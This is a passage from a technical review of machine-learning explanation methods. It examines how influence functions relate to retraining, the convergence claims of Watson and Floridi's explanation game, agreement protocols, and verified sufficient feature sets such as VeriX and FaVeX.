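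The solver was not the main problem, at least in small networks. Basu and colleagues could invert the Hessian exactly for a small network trained on the Iris flower dataset, and using the stochastic solver instead lowered the correlation only slightly. The difference was larger in deeper networks.

Some of the mismatch came from the retraining. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million images. A low correlation therefore shows that the two numbers do not match, but not which is the worse measure of influence.

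### Five sources of the gap

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the difference between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because a network retrained from its original random parameters can reach a different minimum from one retrained from its current parameters.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
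- The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The linearisation error comes from treating the model's response to a removal as a straight line.
- The solver error is what remains because LiSSA only approximates the inverse.

The five-number example illustrates the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stops at θ = 3 instead of 4. Retraining without the number 10 then moves θ to 2.5, a change of −0.5, because finishing the training adds 1 and removing the number subtracts 1.5. The influence formula gives −7/5 = −1.4, which is much closer to the removal's effect of −1.5 than to the total change of −0.5.

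Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by removing 20 random training examples from each network's data, one at a time. For each removal, they trained a series of networks, introducing one more difference each time, and measured the distance between successive networks' outputs on the training data.

| Model and dataset | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
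| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

A perfect solver would have made almost no difference for ResNet-20. For the transformer, the only language model tested, the solver error was not negligible, at about a tenth of the proximity gap. That transformer had only two layers, so we can't tell from this experiment how large the error would be in a modern language model.

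Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the current parameters, whether or not training has converged. The PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far apart two predictions are. For squared error, it is their squared difference. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their current values. The PBRF therefore describes how the current model would change if it were trained to fit z less well while otherwise changing as little as possible.

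Influence estimates matched the PBRF much better than they matched retraining. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, their correlation with the change in test loss was 0.09 for retraining from scratch, 0.02 for retraining from the current parameters, and 0.81 for the PBRF. Across four convolutional networks, the correlations with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The rank correlations, which matter to anyone who uses influence scores to rank training examples, were less consistent. For LeNet, the ordinary correlation was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, which can happen when the estimates capture a few large effects but misorder the rest.

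In another experiment, closer to the original question, Bae and colleagues continued training the perceptrons twice, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels most of the effect of longer training. Across four datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the current parameters. In these small networks, influence functions therefore gave some information about the effect of removing an example.

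### Influence when training is random

Training involves random starting parameters and a random order of examples, so the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target should be the distribution of models over many training runs. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is a sound but very noisy benchmark. Suppose an output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example shifts its average by 0.001. Even reducing the standard error to the size of that shift would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

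The choice of target also affects which examples count as influential. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most, and another whose removal barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

They also prove a theorem about convergence as the number of training steps, rather than solver steps, grows. It concerns unrolled differentiation, which follows the sequence of training updates to calculate how the final parameters would respond to a small change in one example's weight. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training approaches a local minimum, this response converges almost surely to the influence formula, plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The theorem needs several technical assumptions but does not require the loss to be convex.

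This is a better defence of influence functions than a proof about LiSSA, because it connects the formula to how the model was trained. In a test on a small regression network, the correlation between the two calculations rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component hardly mattered. But the theorem covers the undamped formula and indefinite training, while practitioners use damping and stop early.

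*f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores of influence functions and two related methods change considerably when only the order of the training data changes, and it defines influence over a distribution of runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead fixes both the starting parameters and the data order. It uses a method called MAGIC to calculate the exact first-order effect of each example on that one run, then checks the predictions by retraining in the same order. The paper defines its target before choosing an algorithm, and the retraining check measures the same quantity that the scores predict. The method requires a sufficiently smooth training process, and its results describe a single run, so another data order could make different examples influential.

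### Validation in language models

Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, which take far too much computation to retrain for each example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used smaller models, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of Warsaw as the capital of Poland. If only the model trained on the full collection preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, the removed sentences must have taught it to do so. They then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly.

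The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but some lacked the property in question, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. This does not necessarily count against the methods, because a model can learn a grammatical rule partly from related constructions. But a user can't assume that the model learned a fact from the top-ranked sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier tests on facts. In models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, was better than an influence method at finding passages that state a fact. BM25 is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants such passages, but it can't be used to identify which of them changed the model.

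These methods are also further from the original formula than those Bae and colleagues tested. Sindlinger and colleagues compress the gradients and rescale them to equal length, so the scores no longer predict a change in loss. One of their three methods replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so it needs no solver. Without further tests, neither LiSSA's convergence nor the evidence about the PBRF supports conclusions about such scores.

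### Choosing the target after the algorithm

Working out what an algorithm already in use converges to is valuable, as it was for LIME. The risk is that people then judge the algorithm's accuracy against that limit, which is circular because every convergent algorithm is accurate about its own limit. The PBRF partly avoids this circularity because Bae and colleagues define it as a separate optimisation problem. They can solve that problem without the influence formula, so the influence estimates could have failed to match the solution.

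Treating the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as the target doesn't extend LiSSA's convergence guarantee to it. The theorem shows only that the recursion converges to the damped inverse. The evidence that the resulting influence estimates approximate the PBRF comes from measurements in small networks, where the linearisation error happened to be low.

The new target also depends on λ, which users often choose to make the solver converge. Suppose example A's influence comes from a direction with curvature 1 and example B's from a direction with curvature 0.01, and their scores before division by the curvature are 5 and 0.1. With λ = 0.01, the damped scores are 4.95 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks first. With λ = 0.1, they are 4.55 and 0.91, so A ranks first. Both rankings are correct for their own version of the PBRF. A user who wants to know which example mattered more still has to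 decide which λ to use, just as a LIME user has to choose a bandwidth.

The PBRF is still the right target for some purposes. Someone looking for mislabelled data wants to find examples that the current model fits only because they were in its training set, and can check each candidate by hand. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST digits. They could find over 80% of the errors by inspecting the 20% of examples with the highest PBRF scores, and influence functions performed similarly. Their only baseline was random inspection, but in Koh and Liang's test on spam emails, influence also outperformed checking the examples with the highest loss.

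Influence functions are also suited to debugging. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on the remaining data made errors on many other children. For one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, which pointed to the cause. The model was a logistic regression, for which the PBRF and retraining give nearly the same result.

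If an author is to be paid according to how a language model would have differed without their books in its training data, the PBRF is the wrong target for calculating the payment, because it penalises changes to the model's current predictions on the training data, including predictions that the books may have shaped. An author's work also consists of many examples, and Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* points out that when a system collects its own training data, removing one example can change which data it collects later, so even retraining on the rest of the recorded data would not show how the system would have turned out without that example.

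## The explanation game: a convergence claim that includes the person asking

Users of the methods above must choose a replacement value, a bandwidth, a baseline or a damping strength, and the right choice depends on what they want to know. The convergence theorems take those choices as given. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi describe a procedure that takes the user's question, beliefs and interests as inputs, and they claim it converges on a set of optimal explanations.

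### How Alice and Bob play

The game has two players. Alice wants to know why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Bob helps her and can run the model on any input at little or no cost. A round goes as follows:

1. Alice states which output she expected or wanted instead, and what kind of variables the explanation should use. She lists the causes she considers possible, how likely she finds each, the actions open to her, and what she would gain or lose from each action under each cause.
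2. Bob translates the model's inputs into variables of the kind she asked for. For a picture of a handwritten digit, these might be curves and edges instead of pixels.
3. Bob runs the model many times and fits a simpler model, g, to its outputs. This could be a linear model or a list of if-then rules.
4. Alice asks what would happen if some of the variables had different values. Bob answers with g's prediction and tells her how large g's error is.
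5. From many such answers, Alice builds her own model, h, which predicts g.
6. Alice updates her beliefs about the causes and picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average payoff given how likely she now finds each cause.

Alice has to name an alternative output because an explanation can be true without answering her question. If a model classifies a handwritten 1 as a 7, the absence of closed loops explains why it didn't output 8, but she wants to know why it didn't output 1.

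Watson and Floridi score each explanation on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy is g's error in predicting the original model, and simplicity is Alice's error in predicting g. Relevance is the expected utility of her best action after hearing the explanation. Accuracy is another name for faithfulness, and the other two cover parts of usefulness. Simplicity depends on the person, because one user may easily learn a rule that another cannot follow.

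The first two scores limit how often Alice can be wrong about the original model. If g is wrong on 25% of inputs and she is wrong about g on 10% of the same inputs, she is wrong about the original model on at most 35% of them.

Since an explanation can be good on one score and bad on another, Watson and Floridi use Pareto optimality to define the best explanations. One explanation dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the other two. The Pareto frontier is the set of explanations that no other explanation dominates. Alice can choose among them according to her priorities and can set a minimum for each score.

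### Two explanations of a rejected loan

Watson and Floridi illustrate relevance with a bank that approves a loan if the applicant is white or wealthy. The law forbids the bank to discriminate by race but not by wealth. Alice is black and poor, and the bank rejects her application. Bob can explain the rejection to her by either her wealth or her race.

| Applicant | Bank's decision | Wealth rule | Race rule |
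|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy and white | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Wealthy and black | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Poor and white | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Poor and black (Alice) | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Each rule is wrong about one of the four kinds of applicant. If all four are equally common, both rules have an error of 0.25. Alice can learn either rule perfectly, so they are also equally simple.

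She is deciding whether to sue. A lawsuit is worth 5 to her if race caused the rejection and −1 if wealth did, and not suing is worth 0. At first, she considers the two causes equally likely. Watson and Floridi assume that either explanation raises the probability of the cause it names to 0.9.

| | Probability of wealth | Probability of race | Expected utility of suing | Best action | Relevance |
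|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Sue | – |
| After the wealth rule | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Don't sue | 0 |
| After the race rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 | Sue | 4.4 |

After the wealth rule, for example, suing has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so Alice is better off not suing. The race rule dominates the wealth rule because it has the same accuracy and simplicity but higher relevance.

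The example is a good argument for including the user's interests. A bank could give Alice an explanation that is fairly accurate and easy to understand, yet leaves out the fact she most needs. LIME and SHAP don't prevent this, because neither takes her interests as an input.

However, an explanation gets a higher relevance score for raising Alice's hopes, even if it doesn't help her decide. She would have sued without any explanation, so the race rule doesn't change her decision. The wealth rule does, and by her beliefs at that point the change leaves her 0.4 better off.

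Decision theorists usually value information before they know what it will be. If Alice expects to hear each rule with probability 1/2, her average payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2, compared with 2 if she hears nothing. The explanation is worth 0.2 to her in advance, all of it from the wealth rule, which has a relevance of 0. Watson and Floridi are right to prefer the race rule here, since race did affect the bank's decision, but their score would also rank that rule higher if the bank had never considered race and Alice's beliefs changed in the same way.

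### The three conditions

Watson and Floridi state that convergence on the Pareto frontier is "almost surely guaranteed" under three conditions. The convergence happens as Bob runs the model more times and Alice asks more questions.

The first condition is that Bob and Alice each choose their models from a class with a finite VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of decisions. For example, consider the class of rules that approve applicants above some income threshold. Moving the threshold can give a single applicant either decision, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer one, so the VC dimension is 1. For linear rules with d features, it is d + 1.

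A finite VC dimension ensures that, as the sample grows, the measured errors of all the rules in the class approach their true errors together. The rule with the lowest measured error is then close to the best in the class. If the VC dimension were infinite, Bob might be able to fit any sample perfectly with a rule that is useless on new inputs. The same holds for Alice when she learns to predict g.

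Finite doesn't mean small, though. By a standard result, the sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where V is the VC dimension and ε and δ are the error and the probability of failure, as in the masking experiment. For an image with 60 superpixels that are each visible or hidden, linear rules have a VC dimension of 61. The class of all possible rules has a VC dimension of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Both classes meet the condition, but only the first leads to a practical sample size.

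The second condition is that the effect of every change Alice asks about is identifiable, meaning that only one answer fits the available facts. This ensures that Bob and Alice converge on the right answers instead of fitting their models to misleading data. If a question concerns the model's own inputs, Bob can meet the condition by changing an input and rerunning the model.

Questions about other variables are harder. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not race, Bob needs outside data to estimate how its output would differ for someone of another race. Several causal accounts may fit those data if an unmeasured factor, such as family background, is related to both race and postcode.

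A question can also be too vague to have a single answer. In the toy model of the brain scan, the answer to "What if patch 1 were hidden?" depends on the replacement value. The second condition assumes that Alice and Bob have already settled this, although it was a main source of disagreement for LIME and Shapley values.

The third condition is that Alice is rational and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. This gives her at least one best action with a well-defined expected utility, so Bob can score relevance. The condition does not ensure that her beliefs are accurate, but Watson and Floridi add that she will tend to choose well if her probabilities are well calibrated.

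Suppose Alice initially gives race a probability of only 1%. To raise a probability of 50% to 90%, the race rule must be nine times as likely to come up if race was the cause as if wealth was. The same evidence raises 1% to only about 8%. Suing is then worth −0.5, so she doesn't sue after either explanation. Both rules have a relevance of 0 and the race rule no longer dominates, although nothing about the bank has changed.

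Watson and Floridi describe their conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but the first is not strictly necessary. Nearest-neighbour methods, which classify an input by a vote among similar examples, have an infinite VC dimension, yet their error still approaches the lowest possible value if the number of neighbours grows suitably with the data.

### Why the conditions are not sufficient

Watson and Floridi's own example contradicts their claim that a round that meets the conditions produces an explanation Alice can't improve on without changing the game's inputs. Suppose Bob considers every rule that uses at most one feature. The round meets the conditions because this class has a finite VC dimension, Bob can answer any question about race or wealth by running the bank's model, and Alice is rational. But since no rule in the class has an error below 0.25, Bob may settle on the wealth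 rule, even though the race rule dominates it.

He could also settle on "approve everyone", which has an error of 0.25 too but gets Alice's own application wrong. The game lets Bob give more weight to inputs that resemble hers. That would rule out this explanation but would not distinguish between the other two.

Bob's fitting step minimises only error. To find the frontier, he would also have to compare equally accurate rules on simplicity and relevance, and look for rules that are slightly less accurate but much easier to learn. If he fits one model to race alone and another to wealth alone, Alice can compare them and choose the race rule. That rule is then optimal among the explanations Bob has tried, but not necessarily within a whole class of models.

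Even a complete frontier may contain only poor explanations. Suppose a model approves applicants who have exactly one of two features, and all four combinations are equally common. Every rule that uses a single feature is then wrong half the time. As Bob collects more data, his measured error converges to 0.5, the lowest in the class but no better than tossing a coin. Watson and Floridi acknowledge that the whole frontier may fall short of Alice's standards. She can then lower them or start a new round with different inputs.

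The frontier also depends on the variables and the class of models that Alice and Bob have chosen. If Bob is allowed to combine two features, he can tell Alice that the bank approves anyone who is white or wealthy. This rule has an error of 0, and she could learn it just as easily. If it convinced her that she could win a lawsuit over race, its relevance would be 5 and it would dominate both original explanations.

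She would then need to revise her list of causes as well. She treated wealth and race as alternatives whose probabilities add up to 1, but the bank would have approved her application if either had been different.

### A short argument about a long computation

Watson and Floridi only outline the argument for convergence. They explain what each condition contributes, but they don't give a formal proof or a convergence rate, or say how many questions would be enough. Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), which also calls for severe testing of explanations, gives the topic less than two pages.

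They claim that convergence takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But they derive this from the assumption that every step within a round takes polynomial time. The only step they identify as potentially NP-hard is Bob's choice of variables, because d features have 2^d possible subsets. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

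Fitting g can also be NP-hard. In the bank example, Watson and Floridi measure error as the share of wrong predictions. Finding the linear rule that minimises this share is NP-hard in general if no linear rule fits the data perfectly. Finding the best linear model with a limited number of features, a common way to keep an explanation simple, is NP-hard too. Bob can avoid the first problem by minimising squared error, which is fast for linear models, but the resulting rule may not make the fewest wrong predictions, so he could converge quickly to a different limit.

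Alice's task is no easier, because exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard in general when she has to consider many causes that depend on one another. The third condition therefore conflicts with the polynomial-time claim unless her hypotheses have a simple structure, as they do in the bank example.

### Watson and Floridi's defence of idealisation

Few loan applicants could list their hypotheses, assign a probability to each and update them by Bayes' theorem. Watson and Floridi consider the objection that their game demands too much of Alice. They reply that science often benefits from idealisations, such as frictionless planes and infinite populations. They add that an applicant who suspects discrimination already has an alternative outcome and a set of actions in mind, and that she can start with vague beliefs and refine them from round to round.

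This is a reasonable defence of the game as a way of thinking about explanations, but a less convincing one of the convergence claim. Physicists can calculate how much friction changes their results, whereas Watson and Floridi don't show how far from the frontier Alice would end up if she made small mistakes in updating her beliefs.

Watson and Floridi's second reply is that Alice and Bob need not be individuals. Each could be a group of people working with software, which makes the demands more realistic but also changes what the simplicity score measures. They argue that Bob shouldn't give Alice the complete formula of a neural network with a hundred layers, because she couldn't use it to make predictions herself. If Alice includes a powerful computer, she can. The formula would then count as perfectly accurate and perfectly simple, but the human applicant would understand the decision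 no better than before.

### Shapley values chosen for the user

A later paper, *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021), turns the relevance score into a working algorithm. SHAP normally compares an input with the average of the whole dataset. Watson's method lets the user propose several comparison groups, such as people of a similar age who received a better score. It computes Shapley values relative to each group and keeps those that give the user's best action the highest expected utility.

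The paper proves that its method is the only additive attribution method that has the standard properties of Shapley values and also maximises the user's expected utility. This is a uniqueness result, not a convergence result. The algorithm stops when it has tried every group on the user's list, and Watson deliberately leaves the choice of groups open because it depends on the context.

He applies the method to three public datasets, with made-up users and utilities. Two of the users, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical data and the same high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert doesn't want to give up carbohydrates, and Ernie doesn't want to give up fat. Bert's explanation gives body mass index an attribution of 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2, which favours a low-fat diet. Ernie's gives them 42.6 and 66.9, which favours a low-carbohydrate diet.

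If either change is enough to lower the prediction, as Watson stipulates, it makes sense to show each patient the option that suits him. But a reader who didn't know about the different comparison groups might conclude that the model treated two identical patients differently.

Another example has the same flaw as the original relevance score. A young Black defendant is considering whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending. Ordinary and rational Shapley values both lead him to sue. Watson prefers the rational ones because they make the defendant more confident that the algorithm is biased, which raises the expected utility of suing. But a defendant who searches for a comparison group that makes him more confident may simply become overconfident. Watson's thesis discusses confirmation bias in connection with the method.

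### Protocols that end in agreement

Other researchers have proved results about exchanges between a person and a machine without assuming the person is a perfect Bayesian. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) presents PXP, a protocol in which two agents send each other predictions and explanations. Each message carries a tag, such as "ratify", "revise" or "reject". The paper shows that the exchange must end if the agents can repeat any one stage at most k times. Termination follows almost directly from that limit, and the agents may still disagree when they stop.

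*Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) implements PXP between an agent that draws on a large language model and one that draws on human expertise. It counts an exchange as intelligible for an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. These tags are easy to record, but they are weak evidence of understanding, since a person can ratify an explanation they have misunderstood.

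Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, prove a stronger result, with an explicit rate. In their main example, a doctor and a model see different information about a patient and take turns predicting an outcome between 0 and 1. They stop when their latest predictions differ by at most ε, then learn the true outcome and move on to the next patient the following day. Over a sufficiently long series of days, they reach agreement within

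1/(ε²δ)

rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days.

The theorem requires a form of calibration rather than full rationality. For the model to be calibrated, the true outcomes must average 0.6 over all the days on which the doctor predicts 0.3 in a certain round and the model replies with 0.6. The doctor has to meet the same condition when she replies to the model. A Bayesian with a correct prior always meets it, but people and programs using much simpler methods can too.

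The rate follows from how much each reply lowers the squared error. In the example, replacing 0.3 with 0.6 lowers the mean squared error on those days by (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.09. Any reply that differs from the previous prediction by more than ε lowers the error on those days by more than ε². As long as the two disagree on at least a fraction δ of all days, each round lowers the overall average by more than δε². The average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can continue for at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

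For agreement to within 0.1 on 90% of days, the bound is 1,000 rounds per patient, more than any doctor has time for. Collina and colleagues also analyse a version where each side names only the treatment or test it would choose. The two sides agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. The bound is then 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values. Like the sample sizes for LIME, these numbers are enough to guarantee the result, but real conversations might be much shorter.

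Collina and colleagues prove that any predictive model can be converted into one that meets the calibration condition, whoever it interacts with. They assume but do not prove that the doctor also meets it. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether real doctors do.

On days when the two sides reach agreement within the bound, the final predictions also have a lower squared error than either side's first predictions. This connects the result to the truth about the patient, which the explanation game's guarantee does not do. But the doctor and the model exchange only predictions or choices of action, so she may get a better forecast without learning why the model's answer first differed from hers.

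## Certified feature sets: guarantees about what the explanation says

The convergence theorems above establish that a procedure settles on a result. Other theorems guarantee that the returned explanation has a stated property, even if another run would return a different one. Most of these theorems concern explanations that select a set of features instead of scoring every feature, and they guarantee that the selected features are enough, in some defined sense, to produce the model's output.

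### Anchors: rules with a tested precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, also developed Anchors, which explains an output with a rule such as "education is high school or lower". The rule's precision is the probability that the model gives the same output for a perturbed sample that satisfies the rule. Its coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, looks for the shortest rule whose precision reaches a chosen threshold.

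As *MAnchors* (2025) describes the search, Anchors starts with an empty rule, tries adding each available condition separately and estimates the precision of each resulting candidate. If any candidates reach the threshold, Anchors returns whichever of those has the widest coverage. Otherwise, it keeps the most precise candidate and adds another condition. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software chooses the shortest rule rather than the one with the widest coverage, because short rules tend to cover more.

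Anchors has to estimate a rule's precision from samples. The early version used Hoeffding's inequality to decide when one condition was better than the others, and later versions use the KL-LUCB algorithm to set the number of samples. This guarantees that, with high probability, the rule's precision is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, up to one in 20 perturbed samples that satisfy the rule can still get a different output.

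Even a precision of 1 depends on how the samples are made. In the toy model of the brain scan, with patches of brightness 6, 4 and 2, masking with averages always gives "tumor" if patch 1 is visible, so the rule "patch 1 has brightness 6" has a precision of 1. But if patches 2 and 3 were black, the sum would be 6, below the threshold of 7, and the output would change. Masking with averages never produces that case, so taking more samples would not reveal it.

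A high-precision rule can also include features the model doesn't use, because adding an irrelevant condition leaves the precision unchanged. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors for text, found four rules that included the word "indie" even though the model did not depend on it. An exhaustive search provably excludes such words, and the paper suggests that shortcuts in the default search are responsible for including them.

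### Verified sufficient sets

A neural network verifier can replace sampling with proof. It takes a network and a range of inputs, and either proves that the output is the same for all of them or finds a counterexample. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use a verifier to find a sufficient set by greedy deletion:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the output can change if this feature varies together with all those already released.
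3. If the verifier proves that the output can't change, release the feature.
4. If it finds a counterexample, keep the feature fixed and store the counterexample.
5. Continue until every feature has had its turn.

The features that remain fixed are the explanation. There is one query per feature, so the procedure ends as long as each query does.

The resulting set is minimal, meaning no further feature can be removed. Each fixed feature has a counterexample that changes only that feature and ones released before it. Released features stay released, so releasing the fixed feature at the end would still allow that counterexample, and the output could change. The stored counterexamples also give the user one counterfactual for each feature in the explanation.

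VeriX lets each feature outside the explanation change by at most ε, so its sets are sufficient only for inputs near the original. In the toy model, the sum is 12. If each patch can change by up to 1, the sum stays at 9 or more and the empty set is sufficient. If each can change by up to 2, any two patches can vary without changing the prediction, but all three together could lower the sum to 6, so each single patch is a minimal sufficient set. If the patches can go completely black, the explanation must include patch 1 and one of the others.

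### The order of deletion

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain its output for (1, 1). If we let x₁ vary first, the output stays 1 because x₂ is still 1, so we drop x₁ from the explanation. We then have to keep x₂, because the output for (0, 0) is 0, and the explanation is {x₂}. If we start with x₂ instead, the same steps return {x₁}. Both sets are minimal, but they have no feature in common.

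Watson and Floridi's bank, which approves anyone who is white or wealthy, works this way. For a wealthy white applicant, the order of deletion decides whether the explanation includes wealth or race. A bank that would rather not mention race can delete it first and still provide a valid proof. It can't hide race this way from Alice, who is poor and black, because changing either feature would get her approved, so every order returns both.

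The order in which greedy deletion tries features can also affect the size of the set. If the model outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, then {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both minimal for the input (1, 1, 1). Greedy deletion returns the larger set if it tries removing x₁ first. It always terminates, but its result need not be unique or as small as possible.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared several orders for checking pixels on a small network that classifies traffic signs. VeriX's order left an average of 852 pixels in the explanation, while an order based on how close each pixel could bring the network to a different output left 287.

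### Finding the smallest set

Finding the smallest sufficient set avoids some of this dependence on order, although several sets can tie for smallest. For general networks, the number of verifier queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each query is NP-hard. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that the problem is much easier for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results.

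In such a model, the verifier can compute separately how far each feature could lower the score. Suppose the score is 3 above the lowest value that gives the current output, and four features could lower it by at most 1, 1, 1 and 3. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first removes three of them and leaves an explanation with one feature. If greedy deletion starts with the last feature instead, that feature uses up the whole margin, and the other three must stay in the explanation.

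But these models can't represent interactions between features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that allowing interactions within groups of some fixed size already makes the problem as hard as for general networks. They can still find the smallest set efficiently if the features divide into small clusters that don't interact with each other. The table compares these sets with the results of greedy deletion on the same models. Each size is the average share of all features in the set, and the second greedy method orders features by the model's sensitivity to them.

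| Dataset | Smallest set | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity | Average times (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 50 / 10 / 10 |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% | 40 / 1,334 / 168 |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% | 216 / 3,064 / 1,620 |
| HELOC | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% | 710 / 2,991 / 3,216 |

Greedy deletion came close to the smallest size on California Housing but returned sets more than twice the smallest size on HELOC, a credit dataset. Part of that gap may come from unfinished runs, because in a related experiment both greedy methods averaged almost exactly 3,600 seconds on HELOC, which suggests a one-hour limit.

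That related experiment covers models whose features interact more widely. To keep the problem manageable, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter definition of sufficiency, under which a feature can take different values in different parts of the model at once. Any set that meets this definition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the smallest such set can be larger than ordinary sufficiency requires. On COMPAS, the smallest such set averaged 50.6% of the features, compared with 39.9% for greedy deletion by sensitivity.

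### What verification costs

VeriX makes one query per feature, so its running time grows with the size of the input. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) confirmed this by resizing images of digits. The size of the network affects running time even more. De Palma and colleagues measured running times with FaVeX, their faster version of greedy deletion. The table gives their averages for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Activations are the network's nonlinear units.

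| Activations (approximate) | Undecided pixels | Pixels in explanation | Pixels with a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Stay fixed | 71 | – | 21 seconds |
| 100 | Stay fixed | 83 | – | 48 seconds |
| 25,000 | Stay fixed | 248 | 0 | 45 minutes |
| 25,000 | Can vary | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| 230,000 | Stay fixed | 452 | 0 | 4 hours |
| 230,000 | Can vary | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes |

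The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the permitted change in brightness was larger for the larger networks. The results for the largest network also come from only three images, and its developers had trained it to be robust to small changes.

The second column concerns queries that the verifier can't settle within the time limit, which was 60 seconds for the two larger networks. If undecided pixels stay fixed, the set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. For the largest network, the explanation contained 452 pixels, more than half the image, and the verifier had not shown that any of them were necessary.

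FaVeX can instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later queries. This gives the verifier more ways to change the output, so it finds counterexamples sooner. But such a counterexample may depend on changes to undecided pixels, which the final explanation holds fixed, and so may not show that the pixel being tested is necessary.

De Palma and colleagues present a theorem that FaVeX always terminates and that the verifier can't prove any feature in the returned set removable. The argument for termination is sound, but an example in their paper contradicts the claim about the set. For a network with nine features, the ordinary procedure returns {6, 7, 9}, which the verifier proves sufficient. FaVeX returns {6, 7, 8, 9}, even though the verifier can prove feature 8 removable.

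*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by using approximate bounds on the network's output and releasing many features at once. Features that are safe to release individually may not be safe to release together. For example, in the model that outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, either feature can vary alone at (1, 1) without changing the output, but varying both can change it. FAME therefore adds up bounds on the features' worst effects and releases a group only if the total stays within the margin.

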